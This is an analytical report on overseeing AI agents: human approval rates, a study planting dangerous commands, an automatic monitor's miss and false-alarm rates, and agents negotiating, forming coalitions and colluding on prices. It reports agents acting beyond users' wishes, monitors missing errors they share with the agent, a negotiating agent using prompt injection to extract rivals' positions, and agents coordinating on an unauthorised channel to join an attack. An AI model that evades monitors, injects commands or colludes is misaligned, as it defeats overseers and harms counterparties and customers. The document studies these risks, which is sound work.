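Anthropic has published figures on how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the table, a turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops.

| What users do | How often |
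|---|---|
| Approve a request to take a single action | 93% of requests in an earlier report, 97% in August 2026 |
| Reject a plan the agent proposes | 39% of plans |
| Let the agent work through a session without any approvals | about 20% of sessions for newer users, over 40% by the 750th session |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Start with permission checks switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

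A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions, so they evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. They can compare a plan with what they wanted, and plans don't arrive hundreds of times a day. But users may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger.

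Anthropic thinks that users change how they oversee agents as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while more practiced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it counts against the view that people stop paying attention. But the reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). This shows that they notice when an agent is unhelpful, which is easier than noticing that it is about to do harm.

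Anthropic also looked at almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls in the simplest tasks but only 67% in the most complex. These are upper limits, since the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. If the same share applied to the 50 agents in the capacity example, and the organisation could identify those calls reliably, the agents would send a reviewer eight requests an hour. At two minutes per request and 70% utilisation, reviewing them would take less than half of one person's working time. The 0.8% figure supports the proposed division of oversight, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most mistakes are easy to undo, and some reversible actions are also high-stakes.

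Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people catch dangerous requests. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded the answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

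The decline over a session fits Mackworth's results and Turan's assumption of fatigue. But most of these testers missed the command while they were still fresh, whereas a fresh reviewer in Turan's model catches everything. Tiredness therefore cannot be the main explanation. It probably mattered more that nobody had told them to expect danger.

The rate might be higher elsewhere. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and someone guarding a company's live database may read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. But even someone who caught two or three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still miss most of them.

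Accident reports give some idea of why users stop reading requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request displayed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval prevents an accident.

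### Can organisations make human oversight work?

One reply to this evidence is that organisations have tested people under bad conditions, giving reviewers too many requests and too little information about each one, and never finding out how well the reviewers are doing. Mitchell et al. and Reid et al. propose remedies for each problem, some better supported by evidence than others.

The most obvious remedy is to limit workload by capping the number of reviews per person, enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks or splitting long watches into shifts. Mackworth found that rest periods worked, but on a laboratory task. Mitchell and colleagues and Reid and colleagues proposed such limits but did not test them on people who review agents. The Claude Code test suggests that limits would help somewhat, since testers did better early in a session, but a reviewer who always performed as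 well as the testers did at the start would still miss five out of six dangerous commands. Rest also increases the number of reviewers needed. If reviewers alternated half-hours of work and rest, their usable time would fall from 70% to 35%, and the 50 agents would need 9.5 reviewers instead of 4.8.

Another remedy is to plant known errors among the real requests and see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a manager gives each reviewer ten planted errors a week and expects them to catch at least eight. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would pass in 93% of weeks, while one who catches only 60% would pass in 17%. If five reviewers shared 100 requests an hour, each would see about 800 in a 40-hour week, so ten more would add little work. An organisation could give a reviewer who scores poorly a break, a different task or retraining.

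Anthropic's study in effect tested this method on a large scale. It worked well as a measurement, revealing a failure that approval rates alone could not. But each tester saw only one planted command, and the study did not examine whether people become more careful once they know some requests are tests. They might, or they might learn to recognise the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever is measured. If a manager rewards longer reviews, for instance, a reviewer can leave each request open for longer.

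Better displays would tell the reviewer what an action will do instead of showing a line of code. An agent could also complete a unit of work and present all the changes together. Or reviewers could be required to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, to counter the tendency to agree with the first answer one sees. Of the three remedies, displays have the most support from experiments outside the field of agents. Goddard and colleagues found studies in which the design of medical software affected automation bias, for example when the software gave information instead of a recommendation or attached updated confidence levels to its advice. For agents, there are only hints, such as the high rejection rate for plans and the researcher's graph of fly legs, and neither is a controlled comparison of two displays.

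Mitchell and colleagues doubt that displays alone would be enough. An explanation can be wrong, and people may trust an agent more because it has given one. Mitchell and colleagues also note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too heavily on AI. If a company makes careful review more laborious, its staff may switch it off. A quarter of Claude Code sessions already start with review off. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend several remedies at once, including some that do not depend on the reviewer's goodwill, such as choosing a reviewer who does not benefit when the agent's work goes ahead.

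*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends saving attention in a different way, by relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This frees reviewers for other work but makes the remaining failures rarer. Passi and Singh observe that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice. An organisation that relaxes its checks this way would have more reason to keep testing its reviewers with planted errors.

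### Should software do the watching?

Software doesn't tire, and it can check an action before the action runs. In Anthropic's study, an automatic check called auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and it did as well late in a session as at the beginning. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans.

Auto mode uses fixed rules to allow harmless types of action, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A language model checks the rest in two stages. A quick first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only the flagged actions. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals.

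The agent's ability to handle many blocks without a person matters because false alarms can far outnumber real ones when harm is rare. Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is real. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, the organisation would need about 60 reviewers working eight-hour days and spending 70% of their time on reviews. Those reviewers would also be looking for rare harmful actions among many harmless ones, a task people do badly.

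Anthropic measured the error rates of its own monitor in an earlier evaluation. It counted false alarms in 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The table applies those rates to the same invented day of 1,000,000 actions.

| Monitor | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers if every alarm went to a person |
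|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: misses 5%, false alarms 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | about 60 |
| Anthropic's first stage: misses 6.6%, false alarms 8.5% | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% | about 510 |
| Anthropic's two stages together: misses 17%, false alarms 0.4% | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% | about 24 |

Adding the second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but the monitor then missed more than twice as many harmful actions. Adjusting a monitor to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

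Sending blocked actions back to the agent instead of to a person avoids most of the staffing problem. After a false alarm, the agent only has to try once more. This works well for programming, where there is usually another way to do the job. But when a purchase has a deadline, a wrongly blocked order could lose the deal, so somebody would have to be available to release it.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model graded the harm. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. After Anthropic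 used some of these attacks to improve the monitor, the share of all the attacks that the monitor missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day. He points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about deliberate attacks. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools they could use to do harm, so that less depends on the monitor.

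### When the monitor makes the same mistakes as the agent

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator may make errors that correlate with those of the system it evaluates, or may agree with that system too readily. Two systems built on the same language model have learned from the same material. If the agent does something harmful because it misinterprets an instruction, a monitor that misinterprets the instruction in the same way will not detect the problem.

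Shared errors can greatly reduce a monitor's value. In the example above, a monitor with 95% detection misses five of the 100 harmful actions. Suppose instead that half of those actions come from misunderstandings the monitor shares with the agent, and that it misses all 50. If it still catches 95% of the other 50, it misses 52.5 in total. A test might not reveal this problem if the testers used only dangerous actions they had thought of themselves. The monitor could then score 95% in the test but catch only 47.5% of harmful actions at work.

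Anthropic's monitor and agent both run on Claude models. To keep the agent's reasoning from influencing the monitor, Anthropic shows the monitor only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. In tests, the monitor did better this way than when it saw everything. But this doesn't prevent mistakes that both would make independently. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

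An organisation could instead build the monitor on another developer's model, although models trained on similar data may still share weaknesses. Fixed rules that don't use a language model, such as a spending limit, fail in different ways from an agent, but they cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. If developers train an agent to avoid the monitor's alarms, it may learn to do what the monitor overlooks instead of learning to do less harm. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same risk with human reviewers. If developers count each approval as a success, training favours confident summaries that a tired person will accept.

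The Claude Code test gives a rough estimate that adding a person as a second check on the software monitor would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed, and 15% of the commands that it blocked. Although people and language models presumably make different mistakes, the commands that the software missed were, if anything, harder for people too, though six refusals are too few to judge this with confidence.

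Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense if people judge a few important requests much more carefully than a long series of routine ones. The rejection rate for plans is some evidence that they do, but the test did not measure this difference, because its testers saw the dangerous command in the middle of ordinary work.

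## How do agents negotiate and form temporary groups?

AI agents can find trading partners, haggle and close deals without a person's help. In a one-week experiment, agents acting for 69 people made 186 deals for real goods. Agents are worse at comparing offers, and in a simulated market they usually accepted the first one they received. Nearly all the evidence on agents bargaining with each other comes from experiments, because companies that use negotiating agents mostly have them bargain with people.

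### From first contact to disbanding

The four hospitals' agents go through five steps to buy their pumps together:

1. Discovery. An agent searches a marketplace or directory for other agents that plan to buy the same pump, and contacts those it finds.
2. Offer and counter-offer. One agent proposes terms, and the others accept, refuse or propose different ones. Each has a limit beyond which its principal would be better off without a deal.
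3. Agreement on roles and shares. The agents settle which hospital places the order, where the supplier delivers and how much each hospital pays.
4. Joint commitment. All four hospitals bind themselves to the order. Each agent has to make its commitment conditional on the other three, because the price rises if one hospital drops out.
5. Dissolution. The agents stop dealing with each other, but the hospitals' obligations continue. Somebody still has to complain to the supplier if 40 pumps arrive broken.

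The fourth step is meant to bind the hospitals, but a court might find that they were already bound at the third if an agent's message at that step amounted to accepting an offer.

A sale between two agents is simpler. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the experiment with 69 people, one agent offered an old folding bike for $75. The buyer's agent mentioned the condition of the tyres and latch and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

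Agents need a shared message format for these exchanges. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, list the main protocols, all of which date from 2024 or 2025:

| Protocol | Developer | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic | requests from an agent to its tools |
| Agent2Agent | Google | messages between agents |
| Agent Communication Protocol | IBM | messages between agents |
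| Agent Network Protocol | an open project | messages between agents, without a central operator |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, with more than 60 organisations | payments, backed by signed mandates |

These protocols carry messages and payments between agents but leave the bargaining to the agents. Bansal and colleagues added a structured order proposal to their simulated market, which lists items, quantities and prices. The buyer's agent accepts by sending a payment that cites the proposal's number. This makes commitments much easier to distinguish from the surrounding conversation than when agents agree in free text.

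### What a group is worth, and who gets what

To judge a coalition, economists first work out the value of every group that could form, which is what its members would gain by acting together. For the hospitals, the value is what they would save on the list price.

| Group | Joint saving | Saving per hospital, split equally |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital | $0 | $0 |
| Any two | $50,000 | $25,000 |
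| Any three | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| All four | $200,000 | $50,000 |

A way of sharing the saving is in the core if no subgroup could gain by leaving. The equal split of $50,000 each is in the core because two hospitals that left would together save $50,000 instead of $100,000, and three would save $75,000 instead of $150,000.

Some very unequal splits are in the core too. One hospital could take $125,000 and leave the other three $25,000 each, because they would save no more than $75,000 by themselves. If it took $126,000, they would do better without it. The core therefore shows which splits would keep the group together, but not which of them is fair.

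The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a single way to divide the saving. If the hospitals join one at a time, the first adds nothing to the saving, the second adds $50,000, the third $25,000 and the fourth $125,000. A hospital's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over every possible order of joining. Since the four hospitals are alike, each comes first, second, third and fourth equally often, so each has a Shapley value of $50,000.

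Different rules for splitting the saving give different results when the members' needs differ. Suppose three hospitals are buying pumps together, and the first needs 500 while the others need 250 each. An equal split of the $200,000 saving would give each hospital about $66,700. A split by number of pumps would give the large hospital $100,000 and the others $50,000 each, while the Shapley value would give it about $91,700 and the others about $54,200 each. All three splits are in the core, so the agents could reasonably argue for any of them, and the choice could change the large hospital's share by up to about $33,000.

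Sometimes no split of the savings is stable. Suppose three hospitals need 250 pumps each, and the supplier replaces its discounts with a flat rebate of $60,000 on any order of 500 or more. Two hospitals are enough to earn the rebate. If they take $30,000 each, the third can offer one of them $40,000 to switch partners and keep $20,000 for itself. The hospital now left out can then make a better offer. A split would be stable only if every pair received at least $60,000, which would take $90,000 in total, more than the rebate provides. Agents could repeat this cycle many times before a person noticed.

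Even a group that would benefit everyone may fail to form. Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, models coalitions that need every member's consent to form but may need only one member's decision to dissolve. A coalition of everyone never breaks up once it has formed. It is certain to form if each member prefers every version of it to any smaller arrangement, as the hospitals do if they always share equally. Otherwise, members may hold out for a larger share. Fast bargaining makes this easier, because members lose little by waiting if the next round is seconds away. Heitzig rules out endless cycling on a fixed schedule, but not cycling at random. He also assumes that members can pay each other any amount to settle their differences, which real organisations often cannot do.

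Principals can cause the same problem by making their agents too tough. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, recall an old result in bargaining theory, that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who is less keen to reach agreement than the principal is. Giving an agent such preferences is easier than finding an employee who has them. But if each of the four hospitals told its agent to accept no less than $60,000, the demands would total $240,000, more than the $200,000 there is to share. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which such tactics destroy the gains from trade.

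### Why agents settle for a good-enough group

A computer can compare every possible grouping of four agents instantly. The number of groupings soon becomes unmanageable as more agents join, as the table shows for a computer that checks a million groupings a second.

| Agents | Groups that could form | Ways to divide all the agents into groups | Time to check every division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | under a millisecond |
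| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 1.4 billion | 23 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 52 trillion | 1.6 years |

Better methods skip most of the divisions, but in general the work still grows exponentially with the number of agents. The agents would also need to know what each group is worth, which depends on information their principals may want to keep private. In practice, they have to settle for a good enough group. If the hospitals' agents formed two pairs and stopped looking, they would save $100,000 in total and miss the other $100,000.

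### What makes an agreement hold

Holding money in advance works faster than enforcing the order in court. In escrow, a third party holds a payment and releases it only when the deal's conditions are met. A coalition member can also pay a deposit that it forfeits if it withdraws.

Suppose each hospital puts $75,000 in escrow before the joint order. If one withdraws, its deposit exactly covers the extra $25,000 that each of the other three must pay. The deposit also discourages leaving, because a hospital would gain by switching only if another supplier charged less than $500 a pump, compared with less than $800 if there were no deposit.

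These arrangements cover only what the escrow holder can check. Software can confirm that a payment arrived, but not that a pump works. Deposits also tie up money, in this case $300,000 across the four hospitals. Paying a deposit is a commitment, so an agent allowed to pay one without approval can bind its principal before the main order is placed.

Hadfield and Koh describe another way to make a promise credible that works for software but not for people. If two programs can read each other's source code, each can follow a rule such as "cooperate only if the other program is identical to this one". The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such rules can sustain cooperation even in a single encounter where each side would normally gain by betraying the other. This would be difficult with today's agents, because a language model's behavior depends on billions of learned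 numbers that nobody can translate into a readable rule, and few companies would show a competitor their agent's instructions.

### How well do language models bargain?

The largest experiment was a competition led from MIT and reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent bargained with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

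Agents with friendlier instructions reached agreement more often but got less from their deals, while agents with more assertive instructions got more but created less value for the two sides together. The agent that took the most from its opponents used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made them reveal their bargaining positions. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The agent with the best overall record reached a deal 81% of the time. Before each negotiation, it analysed its goals, limits and likely counterparty, and it took care not to disclose the analysis.

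Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested how agents find partners as well as how they haggle. In their simulated market, agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features at the lowest price. When the customer's agent received a list of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

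The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

The agents also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13%). These percentages alone don't measure how much customers lost, since an agent loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good offers. But the habit would give businesses a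 reason to spend money on faster replies instead of lower prices. A hospital's agent with the same habit might join the first pair that invited it and never discover the order for 1,000 pumps. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### When the goods and money are real

In December 2025, Anthropic had Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would like to sell and buy. Each employee received a $100 budget and an agent that traded for them on the company's internal chat system. Nobody could approve a deal or intervene, which Anthropic says it does not recommend for real deployments. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. The results were mostly sensible, but one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

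Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was.

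People did not notice the difference. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A person who reviewed every deal after the fact could therefore find each one reasonable and still lose money on most of them. To notice the loss, the reviewer would need to know what other agents had paid for the same things.

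In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its chance of selling, or on prices once Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but competitors there had days to refine detailed strategies, whereas Anthropic's participants mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. The competitors also all used the same model, so only their instructions could make a difference. Project Deal was much smaller than the competition, and its participants were colleagues who had volunteered, so it is weak evidence about bargaining between companies with opposed interests.

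### Does it help if people check each offer?

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who played trading games in groups of three. The players exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players, and earned a cash bonus that averaged $4.50. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on the player's own plan. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. In all three games, players could decline the help on any turn.

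When players were asked which assistant they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate, but groups did best with the delegate. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved about 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, the coach by three, and the adviser by less than one. Zhu and colleagues think that people reduced their gains by changing or ignoring good suggestions, often in favour of cautious trades that looked fair.

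If this is right, requiring principals to approve each offer would cost them money, which supports leaving negotiation to agents. But the evidence is weak. The delegate's effect was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Players also had only 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took about 11 of them to answer. With the adviser and coach, this left players less time to think, which may explain some of the poor results. Every chip also had a known value, so the model, unlike the snowboard buyer's agent, did not have to guess what its principal wanted.

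### Coalitions among agents with their own tasks

Most experiments have agents bargain in pairs. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five programming agents that had to share one computer. Each agent had its own task and deadline, and could run code only when its turn came. Before each round of turns, the agents bid credits for a place in the queue, could message each other privately, and voted on the order. They were told to base the order mainly on the size of the bids.

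Kumar and colleagues found that four recent models formed coalitions in 10% to 27% of rounds. For example, two agents might agree to take turns at the front of the queue for the rest of the task. The other four models, most of them smaller or older, formed none. Depending on the model, coalition members favoured each other over an outsider with a similar claim in up to 6% of rounds. The researchers used language models to classify the rounds, so the percentages are only as accurate as those classifications.

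The coalitions depended on memory. With GLM-5.3, the model that formed the most coalitions, none formed when the agents could not remember earlier rounds. The groups in the proposal are meant to be temporary, but agents that remember each other can carry a bargain into the next job. Some agents in this experiment gave up a better place in the queue to keep an earlier promise. A principal might want its agent to be this reliable, or might object to losing its place for a promise it never approved. An organisation could clear its agents' memory after each coalition, but the agents would also lose what they had learned about which partners to trust.

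The arrangements did not always last, and some ended in bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues have not yet established whether the arrangements helped or harmed the group as a whole. Taking turns avoids arguments, but it resembles how colluding firms take turns winning contracts.

The five experiments differ in how much anyone stood to lose:

| Experiment | Whom the agents acted for | What was at stake | Could a person step in? |
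|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | people who wrote the instructions, in invented roles | prizes for the best agents | no |
| Bansal and colleagues | simulated customers and businesses | nothing real | no |
| Anthropic | 69 employees | their belongings and $100 each | no |
| Zhu and colleagues | 243 paid players | small cash bonuses | yes, except when the delegate moved |
| Kumar and colleagues | nobody | credits with no outside value | no |

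Of the five studies, only Project Deal had agents trade real goods on behalf of real principals, and it did not test coalitions. SCARCE tested coalitions, but without principals or money. None tested anything like the hospitals' joint purchase, in which agents for separate organisations form a group and spend the organisations' money.

### What companies use today

In most commercial uses, only one side has an agent. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which in 2022 began using an agent from the company Pactum to renegotiate contracts with people at its suppliers. Walmart's staff could not have handled these contracts one by one. In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in consumer products. Shopping agents such as OpenAI's Operator used websites built for people, while business assistants such as Amazon's Rufus answered human customers.

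There are a few signs of AI agents acting on both sides of a negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a November 2023 CNBC report about an AI system that negotiated a legal contract without human involvement. In the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, however, customer-service systems with several agents usually passed a query from one agent to the next, with only one active at a time and no bargaining between them.

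Dealing between agents may instead begin with consumers. Reid and colleagues report that personal agents such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests with a high degree of freedom, have started using companies' customer services. Consumers need nobody's permission to deploy these agents, so a company that built its service agent to answer people could find it dealing with another agent without having decided to allow this.

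## What can go wrong before anyone is asked to approve?

People who supervise only the final act of a negotiation miss harm that happens earlier and harm that no single act causes. German petrol stations that left pricing to software earned higher margins, though no single decision was one an approver would have stopped. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI exchanged messages for days on a channel nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

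The second half of the proposal leaves bargaining and coalitions to the agents, on the assumption that a checkpoint at the end will catch whatever went wrong on the way. For that to work:

- the harm has to come from an act large enough to trigger the checkpoint;
- little harm can happen before that act;
- the approver has to be able to recognise the harm from what the agents show;
- the agents must have no way of doing harm that avoids the checkpoint.

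### Prices that rise without an agreement

Tacit collusion occurs when competitors' prices settle above the competitive level without the sellers agreeing or communicating. It requires only that each seller expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether AI agents do this. Two agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round an agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not send each other messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating. A standard formula determined how much each firm sold:

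Units sold by firm 1 = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs the firm 1 to supply. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal competition | 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
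| The prices a single owner of both firms would choose | 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 undercuts firm 2 | 1.660 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Firm 1 earns an extra 7.5 per round by undercutting, until firm 2 reacts. If both prices then fall to the competitive level, firm 1 earns 11.4 less per round than it did before the cut. If firm 2 takes ten rounds to react, firm 1 gains 75, and a price war would have to last seven rounds to cancel that gain. If firm 2 reacts after one round, one round of price war is enough. Software that watches competitors constantly can therefore make price cuts unprofitable.

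Fish and colleagues ran the market 42 times with GPT-4, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the goal was profit. The other encouraged the agent to explore and noted that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the first set, the two firms' combined profit came close to what a single owner could have earned, and some prices were higher than a single owner would have charged.

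Fear of price wars explains only part of the result. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the round, its price rose by 0.039 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive price and the single owner's price. The agents also retaliated more mildly than in the example above. For each 1.00 the competitor took off its price, they cut theirs by about 0.10 on average in the next round, even under the instructions that led to more retaliation.

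The result held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, though the market was still simple, with a single fixed length of play. The problem could be worse in more realistic conditions because agents may be able to talk. Fish and colleagues point to an Andon Labs experiment in which agents used other ways of communicating to collude. Agents can also divide a market among themselves instead of raising prices together, as simulated firms selling several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

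*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, though for an older kind of software. It studies German petrol retailing, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to competitors. About a fifth of stations changed in at least two such ways within four weeks. Stations that adopt software may differ from others anyway, so they used adoption across a station's brand to isolate the software's effect.

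*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary for competition lawyers by two members of the team, puts the average rise in margins at roughly 15%. In places with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower figures, 9% on average and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but in each version stations without a local competitor gained little or nothing, and margins in the smallest markets rose only if every station adopted.

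Better forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also help a station with no competitors. Adopting stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company, and they cannot tell whether competing stations used the same product.

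An approval checkpoint would do little about this. Each price looks normal next to the competitor's, and the person approving it works for the seller, which profits at the customers' expense. If pump suppliers' agents drifted into charging 10% more, the four hospitals' joint order would cost another $80,000, and no approver at any supplier would have had a reason to object. The suppliers might not have broken the law either. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that adopts pricing software on its own initiative does not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, because authorities look for communication between competitors.

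One reply is that people collude too. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of Europe's truck makers, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016 for coordinating prices over many years. Managers may also prefer high prices without a cartel. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with stronger cognitive skills favoured keeping prices up, while those with weaker skills favoured undercutting and made less profit.

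So human pricing is a poor standard for judging whether agents are colluding. But human cartels contain people who know about them and can confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel to the Commission. When two agents settle on high prices without communicating, perhaps nobody at either company knows. Asking the agent doesn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it would not.

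### Secrets given away while bargaining

If an agent reveals a secret while negotiating, a person can still refuse the deal but can't take the secret back. Suppose a hospital's agent may pay up to $1,000 a pump and the supplier would accept $750. If the two agents split the difference, the price is $875. If the supplier's agent learns of the $1,000 limit, it can hold out for $990, which costs the hospital an extra $28,750 on 250 pumps. The $247,500 total is below the hospital's $300,000 approval limit and slightly below the list price, so even a careful approver might think the agent had done well.

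This can happen even if the hospital's agent never states its limit. If the supplier's agent knows the limit is between $700 and $1,000, it can ask whether $850 would be acceptable, then try a higher or lower figure depending on the answer. Each honest answer halves the range, so after five answers the supplier knows the limit to within $10, and no one has committed to anything.

In the MIT-led negotiation competition, one agent got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions. The competition used small models in invented roles, so it provides little evidence of how often companies would lose money this way. The most successful agent kept its own analysis private, which suggests that good instructions help.

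Even non-binding messages between competitors can cause legal problems. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission found container shipping companies signalling future price rises through public announcements. The announcements were not binding, but the Commission made the companies stop publishing such intentions. In 2025 the Commission fined the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included exchanging commercially sensitive information. If an agent mentions its principal's planned prices to a competitor's agent while the two discuss a joint purchase, it could create legal trouble before there is any deal to approve.

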